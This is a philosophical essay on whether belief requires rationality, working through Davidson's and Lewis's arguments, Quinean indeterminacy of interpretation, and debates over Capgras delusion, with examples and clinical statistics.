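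In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen discusses a teacher who wants to insult a student, decides that on balance he shouldn't, and does it anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Davidson traces the contradiction to what he calls the principle of continence, that one should act on one's best judgement. He thinks every rational agent accepts this principle, so the teacher accepts it and violates it at the same time. Without it, the teacher's attitudes wouldn't strictly contradict each other. He can consistently think the insult would be good in so far as it would be satisfying and bad in so far as it would be cruel. According to Davidson, the teacher's decision that on balance he shouldn't is also relative to the reasons he has considered, so it doesn't contradict his intention to go ahead.

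In Davidson's explanation, the teacher's desire is a reason for the insult, though his other reasons outweigh it. The desire also causes him to set aside the principle of continence, but it is not a reason for doing so. Causes of this kind are familiar between people, since I can make you lose your temper without giving you a reason to lose it. Davidson therefore divided the mind into semi-independent parts. Each contains beliefs and desires that make sense together, and a state in one part can cause a change in another without being a reason for it. Amen stresses that this division is a metaphor required by the logic of interpretation, not a discovery about how the mind is built.

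The division lets the interpreter distinguish believing a contradiction from believing two things that contradict each other. She should never report that the husband believes "she is my wife and she is not my wife". But she can report that he believes the woman is his wife and also believes the woman is an impostor, provided he keeps the two beliefs apart. That would explain why he calls his wife an impostor when the doctor asks and sits down to dinner with her in the evening.

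John Heil thinks that this machinery is unnecessary. On his account, the teacher's desire is stronger than its place in his own ranking warrants, so he acts on it. Amen replies that this describes weakness of will but doesn't explain how someone can hold a principle and break it. The reply works only if we agree with Davidson that an open contradiction in one mind would be unintelligible. For anyone who doubts that, Heil's explanation seems to be enough.

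Ota (2005) raises a different objection in *How Are Irrational Beliefs to Be Explained?*, arguing that the division seems inconsistent with Davidson's holism, the view that each belief gets its content from its links to others. For the husband's two beliefs to conflict, "wife" must have the same content in both parts of his mind, so both parts must contain most of what he knows about wives, marriage and this woman. Davidson can allow the parts to overlap, but then he has to explain why the shared beliefs don't bring the two conflicting ones together.

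If an interpreter may divide a person's mind into further parts whenever his words and conduct diverge, she can make sense of any behaviour. She therefore needs independent evidence of the division, for example that the husband speaks of an impostor only when he is looking at his wife's face and never when she telephones.

### Lewis's argument from the meaning of "belief"

Lewis reached a similar conclusion without relying on what an interpreter can find out. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, call it the Rationality Constraint, the claim that the concept of belief guarantees that every believer is at least minimally rational. They set out Lewis's argument in five premises, then reject the constraint.

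1. A theory defines its theoretical terms by the causal roles it describes. To be a gluon, for instance, is to do what particle physics describes gluons as doing.
2. It is therefore true by definition that if there are gluons, they play that role.
3. We all have an implicit theory of the mind, called folk psychology, which we use to predict and explain what people do.
4. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
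5. The role that folk psychology gives to belief is one that makes anyone with beliefs at least minimally rational.

It follows that anyone with beliefs is, by definition, at least minimally rational. Premise 5 is plausible because our everyday explanations assume that people make some sense. We expect a person who thinks it is raining to change his mind when he looks out at a clear sky. Premise 2 relies on a distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact, which Quine rejected. But Lewis didn't think he needed the distinction, because it would be enough if these principles were very firmly built into how we all think about minds.

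The argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to work out what a person believes, so Ellis's criticism of Davidson doesn't affect it. But premises 3 and 5 connect the meaning of "belief" to what ordinary people assume about each other, and psychologists have found that some of those assumptions are wrong.

### Two experiments, and the threshold

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides showed A, B, 1 and 2. He asked which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A also has a 1. The answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people chose the A but not the 2. Many chose the 1, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

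Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right. If five out of a hundred women who fit the description are bank tellers, then at most five are bank tellers and feminists. In general, for any two statements *A* and *B*,

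P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

Other researchers have replicated both results many times, and few psychologists now explain them as slips due to tiredness or haste. Normal human reasoning seems to depart from logic and probability theory in some ways, so if having beliefs required perfect rationality, people would have no beliefs.

But hardly anyone defends such a demanding requirement, and Lewis explicitly rejected it. Nobody could meet it. A person with 100 logically independent beliefs who checked them for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion a second. *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* makes the related argument that we have little reason to withdraw a belief attribution if the belief conflicts only with some remote consequence of the speaker's other beliefs.

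People also get some things right in these experiments. Most see that they must turn over the A. They do much better on the card task when it involves catching cheats, and better with probabilities when the question is put in terms of how many people out of a hundred. Smithies and colleagues find that on every current theory of reasoning, including the pessimistic ones, people reason well in some ways and badly in others. They conclude that the evidence fits Lewis's modest version of the constraint quite well.

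Smithies and colleagues ask how much rationality a believer needs, which they call the threshold question. They accept that the threshold may be vague and may vary with context. But without any answer, the constraint would be empty, because no amount of irrationality would count as too much.

Lewis answered that people are rational enough to have beliefs if we can successfully predict and explain what they do by the ordinary principles of folk psychology. The experimental results cause some trouble for this answer, because they surprised everyone. If folk psychology overstates our rationality, nobody quite fits its definition of a believer. Lewis couldn't revise the definition to include the new findings, since he held that it contains only platitudes that everyone knows. He replied that a state can deserve the name "belief" if it comes near enough to playing the role folk psychology gives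 to belief, as a police description can pick out the right man even if it gets the colour of his coat wrong. This seems reasonable, but hard cases then depend mostly on what counts as "near enough".

### Three claims about delusions

Delusions look like a more serious test than card puzzles. Smithies and colleagues present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Delusions are beliefs.
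2. If delusions are beliefs, they fall below even minimal standards of rationality.
3. All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reject the first claim because they think delusions are imaginings. The psychologist Brendan Maher denied that delusions are so irrational, arguing that they can be reasonable responses to very strange experiences. He was mostly concerned with schizophrenia, but the idea extends naturally to Capgras patients. If a man's wife no longer feels like his wife, perhaps an impostor is the best explanation he can find.

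The impostor hypothesis is still a poor explanation, because the patient has to consider how likely each hypothesis was before the strange feeling began. Suppose, generously, that one wife in ten million has been replaced by a double, and that one husband in a hundred thousand has a brain injury that dulls his response to his wife's face. Both would explain the feeling equally well, so the injury is a hundred times more likely. A patient who settles on the impostor has ignored this difference.

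Others suggest that the patient simply believes what he sees, without trying to explain it, because his experience presents the woman as someone else. Smithies and colleagues doubt that vision can present a person's identity, rather than just her appearance. Even if it can, he doesn't see that someone abducted his wife, and his experience doesn't explain why he keeps his belief when everyone gives him good evidence against it.

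Lisa Bortolotti accepts that delusions are beliefs and that they are deeply irrational, but she rejects the third claim. She argues that we attribute delusions and other irrational beliefs to people all the time, and that these attributions help us explain and predict behaviour just as attributions of rational beliefs do. If a supposed condition on belief would exclude states that help us in this way, we should give up the condition.

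Smithies and colleagues reply that Bortolotti's own account of belief assumes some rationality. She holds that beliefs are related to a person's other mental states, sensitive to evidence and manifest in behaviour. But a causal connection alone is not enough. Suppose seeing a clear sky made a man more certain that it was raining, and this certainty made him water the garden. His state would be causally connected to evidence and behaviour, but in a way that makes no sense. To exclude such cases, Bortolotti has to require connections that make at least a little sense, which is a minimal standard of rationality.

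Bortolotti also holds that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. Her critics use this against her, arguing that a standard for belief strict enough to exclude delusions would probably exclude many everyday beliefs too, so we don't need delusions to refute it. If the standard is weak enough to admit everyday superstition, it may well admit delusions. On this view, the second of the three claims is the false one. I think the reply succeeds against Bortolotti's wording but leaves much of her position intact, since she could accept such a weak standard and still insist that we shouldn't refuse to call a delusion a belief merely because it is very irrational.

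The argument also moves between two different requirements. The Rationality Constraint, as Smithies and colleagues first state it, requires anyone who has beliefs to be minimally rational, while the third claim applies to each belief separately. A Capgras patient may easily meet the first requirement by reasoning well about money, food and the weather, even though almost nothing supports his belief about his wife. Tony Stone and Andrew Young describe the delusion as an island of irrationality in a sea of rationality. A constraint on people gives us no reason to deny that such a patient believes what he says. To deny it, we would need a constraint on each belief, which is harder to defend.

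### Believers without any rationality

Smithies and colleagues' Continuity Argument against Lewis relies on imaginary cases, as they don't think any actual patient refutes him. It starts from real Capgras patients, some of whom are hostile to the supposed impostor while others carry on as if nothing had happened. Smithies and colleagues think all of them believe the delusion, because all of them sincerely assert it. We normally let sincere assertion settle what a person believes, even when the rest of his behaviour doesn't fit. They suggest the best explanation of this practice is that when you consider something you believe, you feel convinced it is true, and a sincere assertion expresses that feeling. They hold that being disposed to feel this conviction is enough for belief.

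Smithies and colleagues then imagine a patient with "super-Capgras delusion". Whenever he considers whether his wife is an impostor, he feels utterly convinced that she is, but the conviction isn't based on evidence and plays no sensible part in his reasoning, actions or even speech. An observer couldn't tell what he believed. From his own point of view, though, it would seem obvious that his wife was an impostor, so they conclude that he believes it.

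The last step is to imagine someone all of whose convictions are disordered in this way, and then a whole species of such creatures, or one that is the only member of its kind. If they still have beliefs, then believers don't have to meet any minimum standard of rationality. Lewis's claim was about our concept of belief, so it would be enough if we could describe these creatures without contradiction, even if they couldn't in fact exist.

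Lewis supplied part of this argument. He allowed that a "madman" could feel pain that has abnormal causes and effects, and he later said the same about belief. In his view, the madman's state counts as pain because it is the state that plays the normal role of pain in most members of his kind. This explains how a single disordered person among normal people can be in pain, but not how a creature whose whole species is disordered could be. Lewis accepted that, on his theory, a disordered creature that is the only one of its kind has no mental states. Smithies and colleagues think this is the wrong result. Lewis's theory also makes whether I am in pain depend on what happens in other people, which he admitted was hard to accept.

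They trace the mistake to Lewis's fourth premise, that "belief" is a theoretical term. We understand "gluon" only through physics, but each of us knows from our own case what it is like to be convinced of something. If that knowledge is part of what we mean by "belief", we can imagine the feeling without its usual causes and effects, as we can imagine pain without them.

### What a functionalist can answer

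Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects as Lewis did, can challenge each step. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to act and reason in certain ways and to feel convinced. He imagines a professor, Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements of individuals are systematically racist. He thinks there is no definite answer to whether she believes what she says. Smithies and colleagues reply that we can't explain why she keeps saying it unless she believes it, and that she may also have conflicting beliefs. But Schwitzgebel can explain her statements by her disposition to make them and to feel convinced of them, without calling this disposition a belief. We therefore reach the imaginary cases without having settled whether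 a belief can lack its usual effects on conduct.

A functionalist might also say that belief differs from pain because pain is a feeling, whereas a person still believes that Paris is in France while he is asleep. Smithies and colleagues answer that the sleeper is disposed to feel convinced if he wakes and considers the question. This makes their view consistent, but it doesn't show that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief when everything else is missing.

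The appeal to continuity is weaker than it looks. Smithies and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to draw a line that included every actual patient and excluded the imaginary ones they describe. But a word can have clear cases at both ends and no sharp boundary between them. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet a table with no sand on it has no heap. Smithies and colleagues already allow that the threshold may be vague, so the functionalist can say that the real patients are believers, the creature with no rationality at all is not, and some cases in between are unclear.

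I think the hardest question for Smithies and colleagues is about content. Their imaginary patient is supposed to feel convinced that his wife is an impostor, but what makes this a conviction about his wife and not about the price of bread? With ordinary people we can point to what prompts the feeling, what they infer from it and what they say, but the imaginary case excludes all of these. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the feeling itself may help to fix its content, perhaps together with causal links to the surroundings, and they leave the full theory for later. There is some reason to doubt this suggestion, because people sometimes wake from a dream certain that they have understood something important and then find there is nothing they can state. Their certainty was real, but it may not have been about anything. John Campbell relies on a link between rationality and content when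 he argues that deluded speech may have no content we can state.

Another argument for the constraint, which Jerry Fodor found in Daniel Dennett's work, is about prediction. It holds that unless we assume people are rational, any behaviour is compatible with any beliefs and desires, so we could predict nothing by attributing beliefs to people. Smithies and colleagues point out that we also predict people by regularities unrelated to reason, as when we expect an embarrassed man to blush. They add that a claim can make sense even if nobody can test it, as some claims about the origin of the universe do.

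These replies are fair about what "belief" means, but they don't help an interpreter much. Blushing may show that a man is embarrassed, but to find out what he is embarrassed about, the interpreter has to assume that his feelings make some sense. If belief is fundamentally a disposition to feel convinced, she can discover a stranger's beliefs only through what he says and does, and only if his words and actions are intelligibly related to that feeling. In super-Capgras delusion they aren't, so even if the patient has a belief, she can't find out what it is.

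## How far behaviour fixes a single interpretation

An interpreter who watches a speaker closely and assumes he is reasonably rational may still end up with two accounts of what he believes. She may be missing a fact, or there may be no fact to find. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, although nobody will ever know it. But there is no fact about Hamlet's blood group, because Shakespeare didn't mention it and nothing else could settle it.

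Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the answer about Caesar's hair, and that the answer about Hamlet's blood is indeterminate. Two theories in physics might fit every possible observation and contradict each other, yet one of them could still be true. But Quine held that only people's dispositions to speak and react could make a translation correct, so if two translations fit all of those dispositions equally well, neither is the right one.

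### Rabbits, rabbit parts and whole sentences

Quine applied this idea both to single words and to whole sentences. His linguist translated "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Someone talking about any of these would assent at the same moments. The linguist might point to the ears, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would rule out rabbit parts only if the word she translates as "same" does mean that, and "part of the same animal as" would fit the speaker's answers equally well. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. As Nimtz (2005) points out, he later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been better, because the claim is that there is no fact about what the word refers to.

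Quine's claim about sentences is stronger. Two complete translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to do, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that nobody would treat as equivalent. Small examples are hard to find, because a change to one sentence has to be balanced by changes to many others. Davidson describes something close to a small example from his own life in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*. He often called things green that other people called blue, always within the same range of shades. He may have been wrong about their colour, or he may have used the words slightly differently. An interpreter can accept either account if she adjusts the rest of what she attributes to him. Some of his remarks about colour are false on the first account and true on the second, but Davidson thinks there may be no way to decide between the two.

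### Shifting every name

An example with three people illustrates the argument about reference. Suppose a language has three names, "Ada", "Ben" and "Cal", for the three people in a house, and one predicate, "is asleep". Ada and Ben are asleep and Cal is awake. A second interpretation shifts the reference of each name by one person, so that "Ada" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Cal, and "Cal" refers to Ada.

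On its own this would make "Ben is asleep" false, since Cal is awake. We can shift the predicate to match, so that it applies to a person if and only if the person one step back is asleep. Ada is one step back from Ben, and Ben is one step back from Cal, so the shifted predicate applies to Ben and Cal.

| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada is asleep" | Is Ada one of Ada and Ben? | Is Ben one of Ben and Cal? | True |
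| "Ben is asleep" | Is Ben one of Ada and Ben? | Is Cal one of Ben and Cal? | True |
| "Cal is asleep" | Is Cal one of Ada and Ben? | Is Ada one of Ben and Cal? | False |

Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values too, since these depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Someone is asleep" stays true because the predicate still applies to two people. In general, let *r* be what a name ordinarily refers to, *P* the set of things a predicate ordinarily applies to, and *f* any shift that sends different things to different things. Then

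*f*(*r*) is in *f*(*P*) if and only if *r* is in *P*.

The match holds no matter who is asleep. If Ben wakes up, the shifted predicate stops applying to Cal, so "Ben is asleep" becomes false. On both schemes, that sentence is true in exactly the circumstances in which Ben is asleep.

Pointing at Ada and saying "That's Ada" doesn't settle what "Ada" refers to, because an interpreter can shift the reference of "that" as well. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, notes that on such a scheme, someone who holds up a ball and pokes it while saying "that" might be referring to the Titanic.

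In Davidson's example, a scheme of interpretation assigns "Rome" to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Many people object that they know they mean Rome. Davidson agrees that they do, but thinks this shows only that a speaker can't swap "Rome" for "the area 100 miles south of Rome" in his own sentences. The shifted scheme preserves that difference, because it also moves the reference of the longer phrase 100 miles south.

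### Thermometers

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate but denied that this makes beliefs any less real. He compared rival schemes of interpretation to scales of measurement. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and its temperature is no less real for being described by two different numbers.

The comparison works because a scale uses only some features of numbers. As Kirk Ludwig explains, we can choose which temperature to call 0 and how large to make a degree. Three rooms at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the ratio depends on the choice of scale. But the gap between the second and third rooms is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales. Similarly, the ordinary and shifted schemes link names to different people but make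 each sentence true in the same circumstances. An interpreter does have to stick to one scheme, because if she shifts the predicate but not the names, "Ada is asleep" comes out false.

Davidson's example of colour words fits poorly with the comparison to temperature scales. He says that he knows what he thinks on either interpretation, namely that the things he calls green are green. But he is right on one interpretation and wrong on the other, whereas "it is 20 degrees Celsius" is never true when "it is 68 degrees Fahrenheit" is false.

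Piers Rawling asks what should stay the same from one interpretation to another, as the rooms do when we change scales. He argues that it can't be the speaker's beliefs, because we identify a belief partly by its content, and the content varies. Suppose one interpreter takes a man's hand movement to be a signal and another takes it to be a scratch. The first has to attribute to him an intention to communicate and beliefs about who is watching, while the second needs to attribute much less. The two therefore disagree even about how many beliefs the man has. Rawling concludes that only the man's dispositions to move stay constant, which would leave no beliefs for anyone to be right about.

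Ludwig thinks that different sentences might still be used to keep track of one belief, but he regards the scratch case as a serious problem. However, Rawling simply supposes that both interpretations fit everything the man would do. In practice, an observer can usually tell a signal from a scratch quickly, because someone whose signal gets no response will tend to try again.

Ludwig also objects that the comparison with temperature would hold only if the interpreter's language drew distinctions that the speaker's doesn't. We can map numbers onto temperatures in several ways because numbers have more structure, but the speaker's language may be just as rich as the interpreter's. The interpreter distinguishes Rome from the area to its south, so the two schemes seem to her to give the speaker's sentence different meanings, and at most one of them can be correct.

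Davidson admitted that interpretation differs from measurement in one way. Two people can agree about the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they can't agree on what their sentences mean before they interpret each other, because reaching that agreement would already involve interpretation.

### Three outcomes

An interpreter who has considered all of a speaker's behaviour could be in one of three positions. Several schemes may fit the behaviour and agree about everything that matters: when the speaker's sentences would be true, how confident he is of them, and what he wants. The two schemes for Ada, Ben and Cal agree in this way. Several schemes may fit but disagree about one of these. Or no scheme may fit well enough to count as an interpretation.

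Shifting the reference of words can neither create nor remove a conflict between words and conduct. Suppose the Capgras husband's sentence is true only if an impostor is living in his house. After the shift, the sentence is still true only if an impostor is living there, and his decision to stay is just as puzzling.

When a speaker's words and conduct conflict, the interpreter can revise her account of either, so she tends to arrive at schemes that differ about what he believes. For example, a husband may say "she is not my wife" and still come down to breakfast with her. On one scheme, he believes the woman is an impostor and stays because he is afraid to live alone. On another, he means by "my wife" only the woman he feels close to. Both schemes fit what he says and does.

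Suppose his brother offers him a room. If he is convinced that he lives with an impostor and is afraid only of being alone, he should accept. If he refuses, a defender of that scheme can add that he dislikes his brother, but the interpreter can check this by seeing whether he enjoys his brother's visits. If she has to keep adding such excuses and they keep failing these checks, she has good reason to prefer the other scheme.

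Further observation settles the disagreement when the schemes lead us to expect different choices and each can be saved from a failed prediction only by claims we can test separately. If the husband dies before anyone offers him a room, we may never know which scheme was right, but what he would have done could still determine which was right. The interpretation is indeterminate only if both schemes fit everything he would do in any circumstances equally well, with equally plausible adjustments on each side.

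Daniel Dennett thinks two schemes could lead to different predictions even when no fact settles which one describes the person's real beliefs. Davidson replies that beliefs and desires yield predictions only when we add a theory of how people act on them, so different predictions needn't reflect different beliefs. For example, the husband might refuse the brother's offer because he puts off every large decision, whatever he believes about his wife.

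The remaining possibility is that no scheme is good enough. Suppose the husband refuses on Monday to let the woman sign a form as his wife, asks her to sign it on Tuesday, and calls the police on Wednesday to tell them that nothing is wrong. If he were changing his mind, the interpreter could attribute a different belief to him each day and should be able to find what prompted each change. If nothing in his evidence, mood or company explains the changes, further observation will only add to the behaviour that every scheme fails to fit.

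### Natural properties and causes

Simplicity depends on the interpreter's vocabulary, as Williams points out, so preferring the simplest scheme doesn't by itself exclude the shifted one. We need a long phrase to say that the person one step back is asleep. If our language had a single word for this, the shifted scheme would be as short as the ordinary one.

Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* traces the proposal to papers he published in 1983 and 1984. The perfectly natural properties are those that physics discovers, such as mass. A property like either weighing three kilos or belonging to a dentist is much less natural, because the things that have it needn't resemble each other. Other things being equal, the better interpretation assigns properties that are more natural to the speaker's words.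 Williams takes Lewis to be measuring simplicity in a special language whose basic words stand for the fundamental properties. In that language, being one step on from a sleeper takes longer to define than being asleep.

But people rarely talk about the properties that physics describes. Noam Chomsky observed that we call the sea water but not a cup of tea, even though the tea is closer to pure H₂O. He thought the difference depended on human interests. Naturalness may therefore not be enough to settle what ordinary words mean. It seems to help especially little with the husband, since physics gives us no reason to prefer "the woman he married" to "the woman he feels close to".

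Davidson denied that causal links give words a unique reference, though he held that basic beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. On that view, "Ada is asleep" should be about Ada, since people usually say it when they see her and not Ben. But he argued that an interpreter could reinterpret the word "causes" too.

In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman thinks this reply overlooks the purpose of interpretation. He imagines a distant planet on which everything happens exactly as it does here. A man here walks into a room and sees a cat on a mat, and an interpreter takes him to be talking about the cat's distant twin. Every sentence keeps its truth value, but the interpreter can't explain why entering this room should give him a belief about the distant cat. She could add that he sees the distant cat, but then she can't explain how. Jackman argues that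 we connect people's words with the causes of their perceptions because this is how we make sense of them, so we can't reassign the causes and still understand the man equally well.

An interpreter also has to choose among causes, since, as Ludwig notes, many different conditions accompany a speaker's acceptance of a sentence. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light from it and the pattern on her retina. Davidson picked the cause that she shares with someone who responds to both her and the table. Byrne objects in *Interpretivism* that if this were right, and nobody had ever overheard him say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant by it.

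Causal links help to identify whom the husband is talking about. The woman across the table prompts his remarks, so they are probably about her. But her face would prompt the same remarks whether he believed she was an impostor or only missed the feeling he used to have for her.

### An interpreter with all the facts

Some philosophers describe an ideal interpreter, who never makes mistakes and has unlimited concentration. Byrne defines interpretivism as the view that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to him. The interpreter can't start with a list of the person's beliefs, or the claim would be trivial.

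Byrne argues that an interpreter needs to know more than what a person actually does. Suppose someone out walking notices a rabbit in long grass, shows no sign of it, and soon forgets it. He believed there was a rabbit, since he would have mentioned it to a hunter if he had met one a moment later. But he moved just as he would have if he had missed it. An interpreter who knew only his movements couldn't attribute the belief. She would also have to know what he would have done in other circumstances, which no ordinary observer could learn by watching him.

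We could give her this knowledge and every other physical fact about him and his surroundings, as Lewis did when he imagined interpreting Karl.

Such an interpreter would have all the physical evidence. If two schemes fitted it equally well but disagreed about whether the husband believed his wife was an impostor, she should report that this was indeterminate, because there would be no further fact for her to find. Byrne notes that she would say the same about any exact physical duplicate of the husband in the same surroundings. Philosophers who think that belief depends on a feeling of conviction could reply that she had missed something only the husband knew.

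### Whether anyone has shown that it can be done

All of this assumes that a radical interpreter could arrive at even one good scheme. Fodor and Lepore (1994), in *Is Radical Interpretation Possible?*, doubted that anyone had shown this. Children learn languages and linguists translate unfamiliar ones, but neither success shows that behaviour and surroundings are enough, because a child's brain may be prepared in advance for human languages and a linguist already knows a great deal about people.

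Davidson sometimes argued that because language is public, observable behaviour must determine what people mean. Byrne replies that we learn many things about the world that our evidence doesn't strictly determine. He adds that even if people can learn a language by observing its speakers, they may not be able to learn it from one who hardly talks.

According to Byrne, Davidson replied to Fodor and Lepore that he had never argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation, only that radical interpretation was possible. He seems to have thought that a radical interpreter would learn just what a child learns from the same data. The weaker claim gives him less to prove, but it doesn't support the premise he needed to show that every believer is largely rational.

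Ludwig and Lepore have argued that interpretation from behaviour alone is impossible. Ludwig suggests letting the interpreter also assume that the speaker is psychologically like her in certain respects, which would exclude many schemes at the start. The interpreter could assume, for example, that the husband's wife once looked familiar to him, as the interpreter's own family does to her. She would need separate grounds for any such assumption about a language model.

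## Campbell's argument that deluded speech may have no content we can state

An interpreter can think of several things the Capgras husband might mean by "she is not my wife". In his 2001 paper *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion*, John Campbell argued that the interpreter may be unable to settle on any of them, however long she watches the husband. He suggested that the husband no longer understands his own words. If so, the husband can be sincere and still not tell her what he believes.

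Campbell was attacking the view, defended by Brendan Maher, that delusions are rational responses to very unusual experiences. Bongiorno and Parrott report in *Delusions and Empiricism* that Campbell called this view empiricism. The husband can conclude from his strange feeling that his wife is an impostor only if he understands that conclusion. If "wife" and "impostor" no longer have their usual meanings for him, we don't know that he believes she is an impostor, so the strange feeling can't explain that belief.

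Campbell also doubted that any experience could make some delusions reasonable. Ohlhorst, in *Rationalism*, gives the example of the Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead. Nobody can have evidence that she is dead, because the dead have no evidence, so a patient with frightening bodily feelings ought to conclude that she is ill.

### From reasoning to meaning

The argument about meaning has five steps:

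1. Someone who grasps a term knows something that controls how she reasons with it, including what she counts as a reason for applying it.
2. When the husband says "that woman is not my wife", he compares a woman he sees with a woman he remembers. The standard way to check whether they are the same person is to find out whether the woman he sees shares his memories of their life together.
3. The husband doesn't use this check.
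4. The meaning of the words therefore no longer controls how he uses them, and he seems to have lost his grip on them.
5. So we can't say precisely what he believes.

Campbell illustrates the link between meaning and reasoning with an unknown connective, "alpha". Suppose a stranger joins pairs of sentences with this word. If his use of it passes Quine's test for "and", we can translate it as "and". But if he accepts some of these compounds and rejects others without any pattern, and infers nothing from the ones he accepts, we can't say what "alpha" means. Supposing that he has a private meaning in mind wouldn't help, because a meaning that made no difference to his reasoning wouldn't explain anything he does.

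Names work in a similar way. In Campbell's example, a tourist points at an office block in Manhattan and calls it "the Statue of Liberty". If he has made a mistake, he will correct himself when someone shows him a postcard of the statue. But he might agree that the Statue of Liberty is a copper woman with a torch who stands on an island, and that the office block is nothing of the kind. If he still calls the block the Statue of Liberty, we no longer know what he is claiming about it.

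A face can't establish who someone is, since a twin could have the same one. Tracing the woman's movements back to the wedding without a gap would establish it, but no husband can do that. He can instead check whether she shares his memories, because a stranger is unlikely to know what the couple quarrelled about on their second holiday.

### No meaning or a new meaning

We might be unable to say what the husband believes because his words have no content, or because their content differs from what we would give them. Similarly, an archaeologist who can't read the marks on a clay tablet may be looking at scratches somebody made while trying out a tool, or at an unknown script. People who discuss Campbell often treat these two explanations as one, although they can't both be true of the same words.

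If the husband's words have no content, he isn't wrong about his wife, because he hasn't claimed anything about her. If they have a new content, what he says might be true, and his doctor doesn't contradict him by insisting that she is his wife. He is plainly wrong only if his words mean what they usually mean.

To judge whether a word has a new meaning or none, an interpreter could look for a regular use. Only a word with a meaning has one, and she could in principle learn it as she would learn any foreign word. The stranger's "alpha" clearly has no meaning, so Campbell's five steps, taken with that example, lead towards the conclusion that the husband's words have no content. But Campbell went on to suggest that delusions have a special place in the foundations of a patient's thinking, and that suggestion makes sense only if delusions have some content.

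### Whether the husband can still check

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended empiricism against Campbell in 2004. They pointed out that the husband may be able to check who the woman is but see no point, because it already seems obvious to him that she isn't his wife. Most people wouldn't check either if a stranger walked into their kitchen and said she was their sister.

Whether this reply works depends on how the husband would respond if someone else carried out the check. Suppose he listens while the doctor asks the woman about the honeymoon, and she remembers everything. He might admit that this counts in her favour but say he is still certain, or he might say that the impostor has read his wife's letters. Either answer would show that he understands why memories matter, since he would have no reason to concede the point or explain it away if he thought it irrelevant. If he couldn't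 see what the honeymoon had to do with whether she is his wife, Campbell would have a much better case.

People can also reject the result of a memory check and still understand the words they use. In the 1550s, Arnaud du Tilh lived in a French village for about three years as Martin Guerre, who had left home years earlier. He persuaded Martin's wife and most of the family, partly by recalling details of Martin's life. Despite those memories, Martin's uncle came to believe, correctly, that du Tilh was an impostor. The uncle had better reasons than the Capgras husband has, but nobody would say he had stopped understanding the name "Martin Guerre".

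Bayne and Pacherie next reply that an emotional response may itself be one of the standard ways of recognising a spouse. Currell and colleagues describe some supporting evidence from people with prosopagnosia, who can't tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. These patients still sweat very slightly more when they see a face they know, which suggests that the brain has a second, emotional route to recognition. Capgras patients show the reverse pattern. If we normally rely on both routes, then the husband is using a standard method when he concludes from the missing feeling that the woman isn't his wife, though in his case it fails.

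But how we recognise someone is different from what makes her that person. A wife is still the same woman when her husband feels nothing on seeing her. Most people know this, because they have sometimes felt cold towards someone they love or felt they knew a complete stranger. So the reply explains where the husband's conclusion comes from, but not why he lets the missing feeling outweigh everything else. It also doesn't cover every patient. One person in the London records thought that impostors had replaced the population of Great Britain. A loss of familiarity can't explain that belief, because nobody finds so many strangers familiar to begin with.

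The London records also contain direct evidence of what patients treat as reasons, because clinicians noted a justification for 13 of the 34. Six reported a physical difference in the impostor, two mentioned a feeling of unfamiliarity, two said that the person behaved strangely or wasn't her usual self, two thought that the person's emotional responses had changed, and one reported a slight difference in character. These patients were probably mistaken about the differences. But a changed face or manner would normally be evidence that two people weren't the same, so their reasons suggest that they used "not my wife" or "not my son" in the ordinary way. We don't know whether the other 21 patients had no reason or had one that nobody wrote down.

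### Acting on the words

Campbell's argument concerns how a patient reasons about whether the woman is his wife. Bayne and Pacherie replied that practical reasoning counts too. If a man takes someone for an impostor and treats her accordingly, his conduct is evidence that he knows what his words mean. They cited a figure of 18% for violence in misidentification syndromes, the group of delusions about who someone is or where one is.

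The figure comes from Förstl, Almeida and colleagues (1991), in *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes*. They reviewed 260 case reports and found violent behaviour in 46, just under 18%. But only 174 of the 260 patients had Capgras syndrome. The others had related conditions, such as the conviction that a place has been duplicated, so 18% isn't a rate for Capgras patients.

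It probably isn't a fair rate for misidentification syndromes either. Doctors write up the cases that strike them as remarkable, and a man who attacks his wife is more likely to appear in a journal than one who sits down to dinner with her. *Dangerous Delusions?* (1993) argues that this kind of selection is enough to explain the whole apparent link with violence. The London records, which avoid this bias, showed no physical violence among 34 Capgras patients. If the true rate were 18%, and the notes mentioned every attack, the chance of finding none in 34 patients would be

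(1 − 46/260)³⁴ ≈ 0.0013,

or about 1 in 750. The notes may have missed some attacks, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

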